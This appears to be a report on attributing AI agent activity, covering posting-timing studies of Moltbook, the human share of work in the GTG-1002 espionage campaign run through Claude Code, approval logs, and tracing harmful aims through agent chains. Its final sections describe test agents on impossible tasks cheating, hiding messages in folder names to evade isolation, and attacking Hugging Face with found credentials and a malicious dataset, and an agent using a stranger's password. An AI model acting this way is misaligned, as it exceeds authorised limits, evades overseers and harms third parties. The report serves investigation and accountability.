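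Another approach is to set a task with a time limit that a model can meet and a person cannot. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) estimates that a person would need at least 444 seconds for its three rounds of reading and reasoning. However, this estimate comes from a simulation based on known reading speeds, not from timing people on the test. A person could also pass by handing the task to a model, so a pass would show only that a capable model was available.

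Timing is stronger evidence of automation when other signs support it. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined a marketplace where software can post paid tasks for people, and found an account that posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds. It warns that people can use the programmatic channel directly, so it also looked for reused templates and for web addresses where the site would automatically send results. Even if all these signs indicate automation, a person could still have ordered all 20 tasks.

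Timing can reveal something about an agent even when its messages are encrypted. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports that the timing and volume of network traffic were enough to distinguish agent behaviours. An observer might learn what type of task an agent was doing, but not who had asked for it.

### Sleep and working hours

Activity that continues for days without a break, like MJ Rathbun's 59 hours on GitHub, suggests software, although several people working in shifts could produce the same pattern. Nightly breaks are even weaker evidence of a person, because an agent that runs on a laptop stops whenever its owner closes the lid, which may happen every night.

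A daily rhythm across many accounts is also hard to interpret, because it could come from people dictating posts or from when they set up their agents. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of 20,040 Moltbook posts fell within the same six hours of the day, with a peak between 15:00 and 17:00 UTC, which is morning on the US east coast. Half of the accounts were active for less than two and a half minutes in total, and 46 percent acted only once, so much of the rhythm may reflect when people set up their agents. Price and colleagues avoid claims about who operated the accounts, because public traces cannot establish it.

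Security analysts have used working hours for decades to guess where hackers live. Recorded Future's *temporal signatures of hacker organizations* recounts that the first intrusions of Moonlight Maze, a campaign against US government networks in the 1990s, matched the working day in Moscow. It also quotes Mandiant, a security company, as observing that certain hacking teams usually began at 8 a.m. Beijing time. Another company, Symantec, treated a Monday-to-Friday pattern as consistent with state sponsorship, according to Quartz's *If you only work on your malware on weekdays*. In each case the hours were one clue among several. They can suggest a time zone or a salaried job, but many countries share a time zone and salaried work is common.

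Hackers can also imitate another group's hours. Analysts often take the times from malware files, which record when someone compiled them, and Kaspersky's *threat actors master false flags tactics to deceive victims and security teams* calls these timestamps "incredibly easy to alter". MITRE's *Indicator Removal*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists groups that have altered file times. Some Lazarus Group malware, for example, copies the timestamp of an ordinary program such as the Windows calculator. *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* (2016) suggests that, besides hiding themselves, some attackers may want the victim to retaliate against the wrong party. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, warns that logging formats and changes in time zones can make even unaltered timestamps unreliable.

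A victim's own server log is harder to falsify than a file, because the attacker would have to break into the log. But the attacker still chooses when to act. A human team that wanted to appear to work in Moscow once had to keep Moscow hours, but now someone can schedule an agent to act during those hours while they sleep.

### Evenness of intervals

The usual measure of evenness is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. If an account posts five times, at intervals of 29, 31, 30 and 30 minutes, the mean interval is 30 minutes. The differences from the mean are −1, 1, 0 and 0, and their squares average 0.5. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71, and dividing it by 30 gives a coefficient of about 0.02.

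Another account posts at intervals of 5, 90, 12 and 13 minutes. The mean is again 30 minutes, but the squared differences are 625, 3,600, 324 and 289, which average 1,209.5. The standard deviation is about 34.8, so the coefficient is about 1.16. The two accounts differ only in the spacing of their posts, since both posted five times in two hours.

If events occur at random, each independent of the one before, the standard deviation of the intervals between them equals the mean interval, so the coefficient of variation is 1. Values near 0 suggest events triggered by a timer, and values well above 1 suggest bursts separated by long pauses.

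### Li's Moltbook study

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to separate human direction from AI autonomy by timing. Agents on Moltbook had appeared to claim consciousness, found a religion called Crustafarianism and declare hostility to humanity, and Li investigated whether people were behind this. Human involvement was plausible because security researchers had found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that an exposed database let anyone post as any agent. The second version of the study, dated February 12, 2026, covers 226,938 posts, 447,043 comments and 55,932 agents over 14 days.

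Li's method relies on OpenClaw's "heartbeat", a timer that wakes an agent at set intervals. The agent then checks Moltbook, decides whether to post or comment, and goes dormant again. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, while a person telling it to post immediately would make the intervals irregular. He calculated the coefficient of variation of the intervals between posts for every agent with at least five posts. He left out comments because agents often write them in reaction to others, and he discarded intervals under one second as duplicates.

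| Coefficient of variation | Agents | Share of those classified | Li's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% | Autonomous |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% | Autonomous |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% | Ambiguous |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 3,722 | 37.8% | Human-influenced |
| Above 2.0 | 1,665 | 16.9% | Human-influenced |

Li's main figures, 15.3 percent autonomous and 54.8 percent human-influenced, are shares of the 9,838 agents that had posted enough to classify. As shares of all 55,932 agents, they are 2.7 and 9.6 percent. In the Rathbun case, Shambaugh cited an estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54 percent of Moltbook's activity. That estimate appears to come from this study. If so, it misdescribes the result, which is the share of classified agents that posted at uneven times, not a share of activity or a count of humans posing as bots.

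Li then traced each of six viral themes to the first post or comment that contained certain keywords. He checked the timing class of the agent that wrote it and compared how common the theme was before and after an outage that closed the site in its first week.

| Theme | Timing of the first agent | Decline after the outage | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
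| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Hostility to humans | Ambiguous (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human |
| The phrase "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

None of the themes began with a clearly regular agent, and Li concludes that the claims behind the headlines were probably human performances. In the abstract, Li attributes four themes to irregular accounts, but only three began with an irregular agent. Li added the anti-human posts because they declined so much after the outage, reasoning that they had depended on people who did not return. But he says "my human" declined because the outage disrupted the platform's automated suggestions. If a theme can decline for that reason, a decline is not specific evidence of human direction.

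The timing class also describes an agent's general habits, not the origin of one post. Li traces the consciousness theme to a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, which fits "Error Correction is Everywhere", a post Lewis cites by an agent called Dominus. Lewis found that on the theme's first night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after another. If Dominus is the agent Li describes, it posted at irregular intervals and commented at machine speed. Both findings can be correct, but they don't show whether the agent's owner had suggested consciousness as a subject.

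Elsewhere in the study, Li treats machine-like timing as evidence of human control. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about 32 percent of those collected in the first period, nearly all on February 5. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds, and Li infers that a single person controlled all four. It is reasonable to infer that a script coordinated them, although Li also found that the comments were more varied than usual, which counts against a single operator. But if precise timing can indicate a person running a script, evenly spaced posts alone cannot show that an agent acted without human direction.

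### Was the classification validated?

Li did not test the classes on agents whose operation was known, which he names as a limitation. He also compared timing with two other possible signs of human influence, the content of the posts (such as advertising) and features of the owners' Twitter accounts. Neither was significantly associated with timing. In the abstract of the first version, five days earlier, he had claimed that timing converged with both. Li now interprets the three as separate dimensions of human influence, but it is at least as likely that one or more of them does not measure it.

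The main remaining validation is the outage. After a security breach, the site reset every agent's login token, so a person had to reconnect each agent. Li reports that 87.7 percent of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall, and he takes this as confirmation that humans were operating the irregular agents. But an early return shows only that the owner was paying attention, and an attentive owner may still let the agent choose what it posts.

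The figures also have problems. The overall share of irregular agents in the second version is 54.8 percent, not 36.9. The 87.7 percent already appears in the first version's abstract, so Li may have carried the comparison over without recalculating it after he revised the classification. In another passage, he puts the share of regular agents at 47.9 percent in the days after the restart and attributes this to heartbeat-driven agents resuming before human operators, which contradicts the claim that human-operated agents came back first. Li says the outage lasted 44 hours, but his start and end times are almost 68 hours apart, and Lewis quotes Moltbook posts dated February 1 and 2, between those times. Li acknowledges that he worked under extreme time pressure, relied heavily on AI tools and may have left errors.

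The outage may also have distorted the classes it was supposed to validate. An agent that posts exactly every four hours would normally have a coefficient of 0. If it posted ten times before a 44-hour outage and ten times after, it would have 18 intervals of 4 hours and one of 44, and its coefficient would rise to about 1.46, which Li classes as human-influenced. Li describes removing very short intervals but not the long one spanning the outage. If he kept it, agents that had been active before the outage and came back quickly would tend to look irregular however they were operated.

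### Irregular machines

Later work has mostly been more cautious with the measure. Lewis accepts that strict regularity can prove automation but treats irregularity as only a hint of human involvement. An agent may run outside its schedule because another user mentions it, an outside program triggers it, or it is retrying after an error. It may also miss a scheduled run when its owner runs out of paid model use. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets, borrows Li's idea of measuring posting regularity but takes regular posting only as evidence of "automation-consistent behavior".

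An agent can also wake on time and decide not to post. Suppose it wakes every 30 minutes and posts with probability p each time, independently of what it did before. The coefficient of variation is then the square root of 1 − p. An agent that posts half the time scores about 0.71, which Li would call ambiguous. It would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes to score below 0.5 and count as autonomous. An agent that posts almost every time it wakes is therefore more likely to be classed as autonomous than a selective one, although the selective agent may be choosing more for itself.

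Agents that react to events are even more irregular. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that if posts arrive at random and an agent decides independently whether to answer each one, its replies will also arrive at random, giving a coefficient of about 1 without human prompting. Reacting in bursts pushes it higher. Of the 100 most active agents still present near the end of the study's data, 99 were irregular, yet about 26 percent of the pooled intervals were shorter than one second. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that these accounts were automated and worked in batches. Their figures combine posts with comments, so they do not directly refute Li's figures for posts alone, but they show that very irregular activity can come from machines.

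Li's regular agents do not fit the mechanism he proposes. As he understood Moltbook's instructions, agents were to wait at least four hours between visits, which allows six visits a day. The agents he classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, or about once every two hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe instructions to check the site every 30 minutes. Moltbook changed its instructions several times, so both descriptions may be accurate for different dates. But the even spacing may have had another cause. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* that the site nominally limited agents to one post per 30 minutes. Under that limit, a spam script that keeps trying until the site accepts its next post would publish about every 30 minutes and look very regular.

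### Human ideas on a machine's schedule

A person can write a week of posts and tell an agent to publish one each time it wakes. The coefficient would be close to 0 even though the person wrote every word. A scheduler removes the sustained effort that Li says makes a regular pattern difficult to fake, and he concedes in his limitations that operators could schedule their prompts. His data probably contain examples. In one group of 156 posts about minting CLAW, a cryptocurrency token, about 64 percent came from agents he classed as autonomous. Price and colleagues describe Moltbook's token-minting posts as formulaic commands. An agent that repeats such a command on schedule is more likely to be carrying out its owner's plan than its own.

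Owners can also influence scheduled posts without dictating them. Luo and colleagues matched 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' Twitter accounts and compared them on 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users, even when the owners had not written a public description for them. The researchers suggest that agents pick up these traits from everyday work with their owners, though they could not see the private instruction files. This resemblance does not show that an owner directed a particular post, since an owner who often discusses cryptocurrency may not have asked for a post about it. But a regular posting schedule is compatible with a good deal of human influence on content.

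In the opposite case, a person changes the timing but doesn't supply the idea. Lewis quotes a Moltbook post in which an agent called S1nth wrote that its owner had told it to go and post while he scrolled through his phone. The agent's account is weak evidence of what its owner did, but such a prompt would be ordinary. It would produce a post at an odd time and make the agent look human-directed by Li's measure, even though the model had chosen the subject.

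Activity times are much more informative when read alongside the operator's messages. If an agent has been silent for hours and then posts an attack 40 seconds after its operator writes to it, the message probably triggered the post. The investigator can then read the message to see whether it asked for an attack or only for a post. Without the message, the investigator would see only another irregular interval between posts.

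## How can the human share of an operation be measured?

An investigator who has an operator's messages, approvals and activity times can estimate how much of an operation people did themselves. Accounts of AI-run attacks often give this as a percentage. The best-known figure is Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. Such a figure describes execution and can change greatly depending on what the investigator counts.

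### The division of labour in GTG-1002

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them (four, according to VentureBeat). The attackers built a program that ran several instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected them to ordinary hacking tools. Claude received each attack as small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or testing a password. The attackers also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defences.

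A person began each attack by entering a target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, found a weakness, wrote code to exploit it and reported its findings to a person, who decided whether to proceed with the break-in. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and other credentials and worked out which systems each one gave access to. People authorised the use of these credentials to reach further systems, although in another passage Anthropic mentions authorisation only for particularly sensitive systems. Claude then searched databases and sorted their contents by intelligence value, and people made the final decision about what to take and keep.

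### The evidence for 80 to 90 percent

Anthropic bases its estimate on the campaign's tempo, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. Thousands of requests came at the peak, often several per second, which is faster than people could have typed them. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic first gave the rate as thousands of requests per second, but corrected this a day later.

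Anthropic also compared how much data Claude read with how much text it wrote. When a person uses a model as an adviser, much of the output is explanation for that person. Here the two amounts differed widely, which Anthropic takes as confirmation that Claude was analysing the stolen data itself. This is reasonable evidence about the type of work, though a customer who had a model search a large archive might produce a similar ratio.

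These observations support the claim that Claude did most of the technical work, but none of them yields a percentage, and Anthropic has not published its calculation. The published percentages are also shares of different totals. The full report credits Claude with 80 to 90 percent of "tactical work", which leaves out strategy, but puts the human share at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort", which presumably includes it. The shorter post credits Claude with 80 to 90 percent of the whole campaign. The same percentage is unlikely to be right for all three totals.

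### Different counts of the same work

Anthropic gives two examples of how long Claude and a human operator each worked. In the first, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the exploitation. In the second, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting data from a database, and the operator worked for 5 to 20 minutes.

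The human share by time is the human minutes divided by the total human and AI minutes. In the first example, it ranges from 0.8 percent, if the operator took 2 minutes and Claude took 4 hours (2 ÷ 242), to 14.3 percent, if the operator took 10 minutes and Claude took 1 hour (10 ÷ 70). The same method gives 1.4 to 14.3 percent for the second example. Each range pairs the shortest reviews with the longest runs at the low end and the reverse at the high end. If longer runs needed longer reviews, the human share would be about 3 to 5 percent, well below Anthropic's estimate for total effort.

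Counting steps gives a higher human share than counting requests. Anthropic lists 14 actions by Claude and 2 by the operator in the first example, and 9 and 2 in the second. The resulting human shares, 12.5 and 18 percent, happen to fall within Anthropic's range, but they depend on how finely whoever writes the list divides the work. If people made six decisions during an attack that took 3,000 requests (an invented number), counting requests would put their share at 0.2 percent.

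| What is counted | Human share |
|---|---|
| Time, vulnerability example | 0.8 to 14.3% |
| Time, database example | 1.4 to 14.3% |
| Listed actions, vulnerability example | 12.5% |
| Listed actions, database example | 18% |
| Decisions at the approval points in both examples | 100% |
| Total effort, as Anthropic estimates it | 10 to 20% |

Each example has one approval point, where a person made the decision. For a whole campaign, Anthropic estimates perhaps four to six critical decision points, all decided by people. Claude also made many choices between these points, such as which accounts to examine, and counting those too would lower the human share again. Approval points are still worth examining separately because they show which decisions the attackers wanted to keep for themselves.

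Approvals do not cover every serious step. In the database example, Claude created a hidden account for later access, but the only approval Anthropic lists is for the final choice of data to take. Anthropic does not say whether the framework's instructions asked for hidden accounts. If they did, a person directed that step without approving it individually.

### Disputes about the figure

Much of the human work happened before Claude started. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part and took intensive human effort. The measured human share therefore depends heavily on whether the count includes preparation. As an invented example, suppose two people each spent four 40-hour weeks on the framework (320 hours) and Claude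 then worked for 10 hours on each of 30 targets (300 hours). People would have supplied more than half of the hours before reviewing anything.

The framework also makes it harder to tell what Claude itself did. Anthropic says that Claude divided attacks into tasks, but also that the framework's own logic tracked each attack and managed the transitions between phases. If code written by people chose the next phase, some of what looked like Claude's autonomy was a fixed program carrying out their plan.

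This coordination made the campaign unusual. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. GTG-1002 used 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors each used, but received the maximum risk score of 100. Guru, Moix and Klein attribute the difference to an AI agent that linked the stages of the attack and decided in real time what to do. The published evidence does not separate the agent's contribution from the framework's.

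Outside researchers quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* disagreed about the 90 percent figure. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted it because linking complex attack phases without human checks is still difficult. She also thought existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiency. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details plausible but thought the account was probably overstated, since state-backed groups have used automation for years. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial but thought the AI had largely coordinated them.

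Anthropic's account supports Mitrokotsa's point about human checks. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to validate its results. Anthropic could see only what happened in Claude. If the attackers tested a password by hand or discussed a report among themselves, that time would be missing from Anthropic's records, and its estimate of human effort would be too low.

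Anthropic published no prompts and no count of human interventions. According to CyberScoop, Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, noted that the public still did not know how often people had to intervene or how reliable Claude's output was. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help others recognise an intrusion. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these privately. Such indicators would help confirm that the attacks took place, but measuring the human share requires the prompts and approvals.

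Klein also estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. If one operator replaced that team, a person supplied a tenth of the labour. That would match the low end of Anthropic's range, but Anthropic has not said that it reasoned this way. The group's working hours also suggest that the agents depended on people. According to Klein, the group operated mostly from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. and not at weekends, whereas agents that needed nobody to start them or approve the next stage could have continued overnight.

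### What an approval record can contain

To count human decisions, an investigator needs to know who or what allowed each tool call. Claude Code can export a log of these decisions to a system the operator chooses. Anthropic's current documentation lists the following sources for a decision.

| Recorded source | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `user_temporary` | A person allowed the call once or, for some file operations, for the rest of the session |
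| `user_permanent` | A person chose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule |
| `user_reject` | A person refused |
| `user_abort` | A person dismissed the request without answering |
| `hook` | An automatic check, which the operator can add, decided |
| `config` | A setting, saved rule or earlier permission decided, or the tool was inherently safe |

Some of these labels can mislead. When a person saves a rule in an ordinary interactive session, later calls that match it appear as `config`. In a non-interactive session, which another program may have started, later matches appear as `user_permanent`. One approval by a person could therefore produce hundreds of entries that look like human decisions. An AI may also have given an approval attributed to a hook, because a hook can be a prompt to a model or another agent.

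The `config` label covers too many cases to show much about human involvement. The decision may have come from company policy, an employee's saved rule or a mode that skips approval requests, and the event does not record which. Claude Code also uses this label when the approval request itself fails. A separate event records each change of permission mode and, in many cases, what triggered it, such as a keyboard shortcut. An investigator can compare these events with the settings files as they stood at the time.

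By default, Claude Code's log omits the text of prompts and the details of tool calls, so it may show that someone allowed a command at 14:02 without showing the command. Claude Code also logs a "user prompt" event for turns that it starts on its own, so counting these events would overstate the number of human messages. A more direct measure separates the time a user spends on keyboard activity from the time the program spends working. An investigator could use it to calculate the human share of a session, but it would miss anything the user did elsewhere.

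### What a click proves

A genuine click shows that someone allowed a tool call, but it is weak evidence that they understood it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who receive many requests stop paying close attention to them. Willison likewise thinks that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour.

Claude Code's optional traces record how long each tool call waited for a permission decision, which can help show whether the person reviewed it. If someone approved a 300-line script after two seconds, they almost certainly had not read it. A long wait is harder to interpret, because the person may have been reading or away from the desk. In the kitchenware shop's record, the employee took 37 seconds to approve the search script, which is enough time to read a short description but probably not to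 work out everything the script might find.

What the person saw also matters. In GTG-1002, operators received reports of the findings and spent minutes on them before approving a break-in. They had reason to read closely, because Claude's claims were often wrong. Their approvals are much better evidence that they knew what they were approving than a quick click in a coding session.

An approval does not show who had the idea. Suppose an operator orders an attack on a target, Claude recommends a vulnerability to use, and the operator approves it. Claude introduced the method, but the operator's harmful aim did not depend on the approval. If the assigned task was innocent, an approval may be the first time a person accepts anything harmful, and an investigator would need to establish what that person knew from the approval request.

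### How much autonomy is ordinary?

A low human share is easier to interpret when compared with ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides a baseline for Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. It measures turns, which last from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

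Anthropic does not say whether the vulnerability example from GTG-1002, which took 1 to 4 hours, was a single turn. If it was, it would have been extremely long for September 2025, but the framework may have sent Claude many separate requests during those hours. Rarity alone is also a poor sign of misuse. Among ten million turns, the longest one in a thousand would number 10,000, and most of those could be large programming jobs. The threshold for that group nearly doubled in about three months, so an investigator should use a baseline from the same period as the incident.

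Approval habits vary with experience, and human involvement with task difficulty. The first two rows below come from Claude Code, and the last comes from tool calls by customers' own agents.

| Measure | Newer users or simple tasks | Experienced users or complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |
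| Tool calls with some human involvement | 87% | 67% |

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. A record with no individual approvals may therefore come from a session that someone supervised closely. Interruptions would support the idea that someone was supervising, but their absence would not rule it out, because a satisfied user has no reason to interrupt.

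Ordinary sessions can also contain few human interventions. Among Anthropic's staff, the average fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. The four to six decision points in a GTG-1002 campaign are not low by that standard, although a campaign involved far more work than a typical session. On complex tasks, Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and 11 percent of its stops were to get approval or confirmation. An approval point may therefore reflect the model's caution rather than an operator's decision to keep control.

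High autonomy is normal for some harmless work. Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million tool calls from customers' agents for autonomy and risk on scales of 1 to 10. Routine system checks on a heartbeat timer scored 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk.

In these ratings, Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. Anthropic also cannot reliably link separate calls from a customer's agent into one session, so its data on run length cover only Claude Code. Other studies may divide runs differently. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which also uses data from Claude Code, defines a turn as a sequence of interactions bounded by human input. If an approval counts as input, a 40-minute run with an approval halfway through becomes two 20-minute turns.

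### What a low human share shows

A low human share of the time or steps is good evidence that an AI executed most of an operation, but very little evidence about who originated it, because an order can be short. Someone who spends ten seconds telling an agent to break into a company and copy its customer database accounts for about 0.07 percent of a four-hour run, but supplies all of its harmful aim. In GTG-1002, people chose the targets, deceived the model about the purpose of the work and decided whether to break in. MITRE accordingly describes the campaign's techniques as actions the adversary took, mostly by using Claude Code.

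This division of labour has since become common among attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which states, criminal groups and individuals used agents to run attacks. People typically set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. In one theft by suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters, agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours.

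People can also put most of their direction into files before a run begins. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 used agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until it went undetected. In the group's phishing operations, which tricked people into giving up access to their accounts, the human operator mainly edited the skills, or saved instructions, that drove the agents' work. An investigator who counted only messages and approvals during one of these runs might find almost no human involvement, even though a person had written or revised the agents' instructions.

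A high human share does not rule out the model's own initiative either. Suppose the kitchenware shop's employee had approved 39 harmless tool calls one by one and then switched on automatic approval just before the agent logged in with the dealer's password. A person would have approved 97.5 percent of the 40 calls, but the model would still have used the password without anyone telling it to.

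## Where in a chain of steps did the harmful aim first appear?

An agent may take thousands of steps before it does harm, and counting them does not show which one introduced the harmful aim. Investigators can look for that step by tracing backward from the harmful act. They find the text or result that prompted it, then what prompted that, and continue until they reach the earliest step that contains the harmful aim. The author of that step is the originator, regardless of who carried out the rest.

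### Walking back from the act

The result depends on how the investigator words the aim. In the kitchenware shop's record, tracing "getting supplier C's prices" leads to the employee's harmless request in line 2, while tracing "logging in with a stranger's password" leads to line 8. The investigator should trace the narrowest description under which the act is still harmful.

The steps leading to line 8 are easy to trace. The agent took the password from the file in line 7. The script in line 6 had found that file, and the agent had proposed the script after noting in line 5 that C's prices were missing. They were missing because C shows its catalogue only to registered dealers (line 4), and the agent had opened the catalogue because of the employee's request. The chain leads back to a person, but the harmful idea first appears in line 8.

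Each link between steps needs evidence, such as matching call numbers or an unusual string that appears in both. Order in time is much weaker evidence. If an idea appears in one agent's run on Monday and in another's on Tuesday, the second agent may have produced it independently, so the investigator has to check whether the second agent read the first agent's text.

Investigators can also easily stop too early, at the first step that looks suspicious. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), which uses language models to find the causes of failed agent runs, prevents this by requiring the model to open every unread part of the record. The model may then change its provisional answer only to an earlier cause that it can support with an exact quotation. Human investigators could adopt the same rule if they also required the quotation to contain the harmful idea itself. Without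 that requirement, the search would usually end at the person who set the task.

### When agents instruct other agents

Suppose the shop divides the job between two agents. The employee asks the first agent for C's prices, and the first agent tells the second to log in to C's site with the password from the backup file. The second agent's transcript would label this order a user message, but the first agent's transcript would show that the employee never mentioned a password. The decision to log in would therefore have come from the first agent.

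If the employee had instead told the first agent to use the stolen password and it had passed the order on, the employee would be the originator, even though no person wrote to the second agent. An order from an agent counts as human direction only if a person had asked for the harmful part of it. To find out, the investigator compares the instruction each agent received with the one it passed on, and looks for the first version that includes the harmful part. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a study of how to diagnose long agent runs, proposes a method that ends with a similar check of whether an agent inherited a faulty instruction or introduced the fault itself.

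An agent also cannot authorise more than its operator has allowed. If the first agent has no permission to enter C's dealer area, it cannot give that permission to the second.

Every additional agent lengthens the chain, and one missing transcript can break it. Suppose investigators can find the exact action behind any given instruction 93 percent of the time, independently of the others. They could follow a chain of five instructions back to its start about 70 percent of the time (0.93 to the fifth power). At 25 percent, they could do so for only about one chain in a thousand. Both percentages are tracing results from the investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the lower one from before investigators received fuller records and the higher one from after.

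### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) describes an attack that an autonomous agent system carried out from start to finish. A malicious dataset made one of the company's processing servers run the attacker's code. The attacker then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

The company had more than 17,000 logged events to analyse. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own hardware. Within hours, the company had reconstructed the sequence of events, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity.

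The logs showed many thousands of actions coming from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments), but they did not identify the model or its owner. Hugging Face considered whether the model was a hosted one whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. Both possibilities suggest that a person had chosen a tool for an attack, but neither was right. OpenAI later announced that the agents were its own.

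The agents ran part of the attack from a sandbox they had broken into, which a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. Tracing that traffic to its source could have misled investigators, because it would have led them to another victim.

### The trace inside OpenAI

OpenAI's records made a much longer trace possible. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI selected the data, gave them free use of its models and could redact the report. They state that no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions, except where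 noted.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it. They were instructed to use only that vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI had therefore asked for hacking, but only of a particular program through a particular vulnerability. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

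ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets cannot be exploited in the specified way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they discovered that they could communicate by creating folders in Artifactory, a store of software packages, and using the folder names as messages. About 1,200 agents communicated this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

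| Time (UTC) | Agent | Step | What led to it, according to METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 8, about 23:00 | PHASEONE10841 | Starts the main message board and asks for help | Its task was impossible |
| July 9, about 08:00 | PHASEONE10841 | Finds a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asks the board for credentials | The dataset recorded another model's attempts at a similar test |
| July 10, about 09:40 | 38148c | Finds working credentials on the internet and posts them | That request, probably passed on by an agent called MARB051 |
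| July 11, about 04:40 | 38148c | Uploads a malicious dataset that makes a server return unrelated data | No specific instruction named |
| July 11, morning | MARB051 | Posts an alert and sets up a place on the board for the attack | Another agent had reproduced the method and posted it |
| July 11, about 16:00 | JAN183411 | Runs its own code on a Hugging Face server | Its reasoning mentions finding logs of earlier attempts at its task |

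Where the harmful aim first appeared depends on which harm the investigator traces. As METR understands it, the plan to use other people's credentials to access restricted data goes back to PHASEONE10841's request on July 9. The plan to attack the servers with a malicious dataset seems to have started with 38148c two days later. Both ideas appear in a model's output, not in the test instructions.

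An agent with an impossible task could also have followed its instructions harmlessly, by reporting that the task was impossible. The instructions therefore did not imply the attack, so it counts as the models' own initiative in the sense used here. The instructions are also enough to show that the attack was unauthorised. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and others acknowledged the same limit.

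It is less clear what OpenAI knew beforehand. On June 26, agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory and were already leaving messages there. Their heavy use caused an outage on July 4, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. It paused some tests, switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory on July 6 and approved a restart on July 7. OpenAI therefore knew that agents had abused the system, but METR does not say whether OpenAI's staff had also noticed the messages. Knowing about the earlier abuse would be relevant to whether OpenAI was negligent, but it would not mean that the attack on Hugging Face was OpenAI's idea.

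The use of message boards began earlier than the July records show. OpenAI has described agents using unauthorised boards during training since May, a period the investigation did not cover. Investigators would need the training records to find where that habit began, although they need not look further back than July to trace the attack.

### Who wrote the messages, and who gave the orders?

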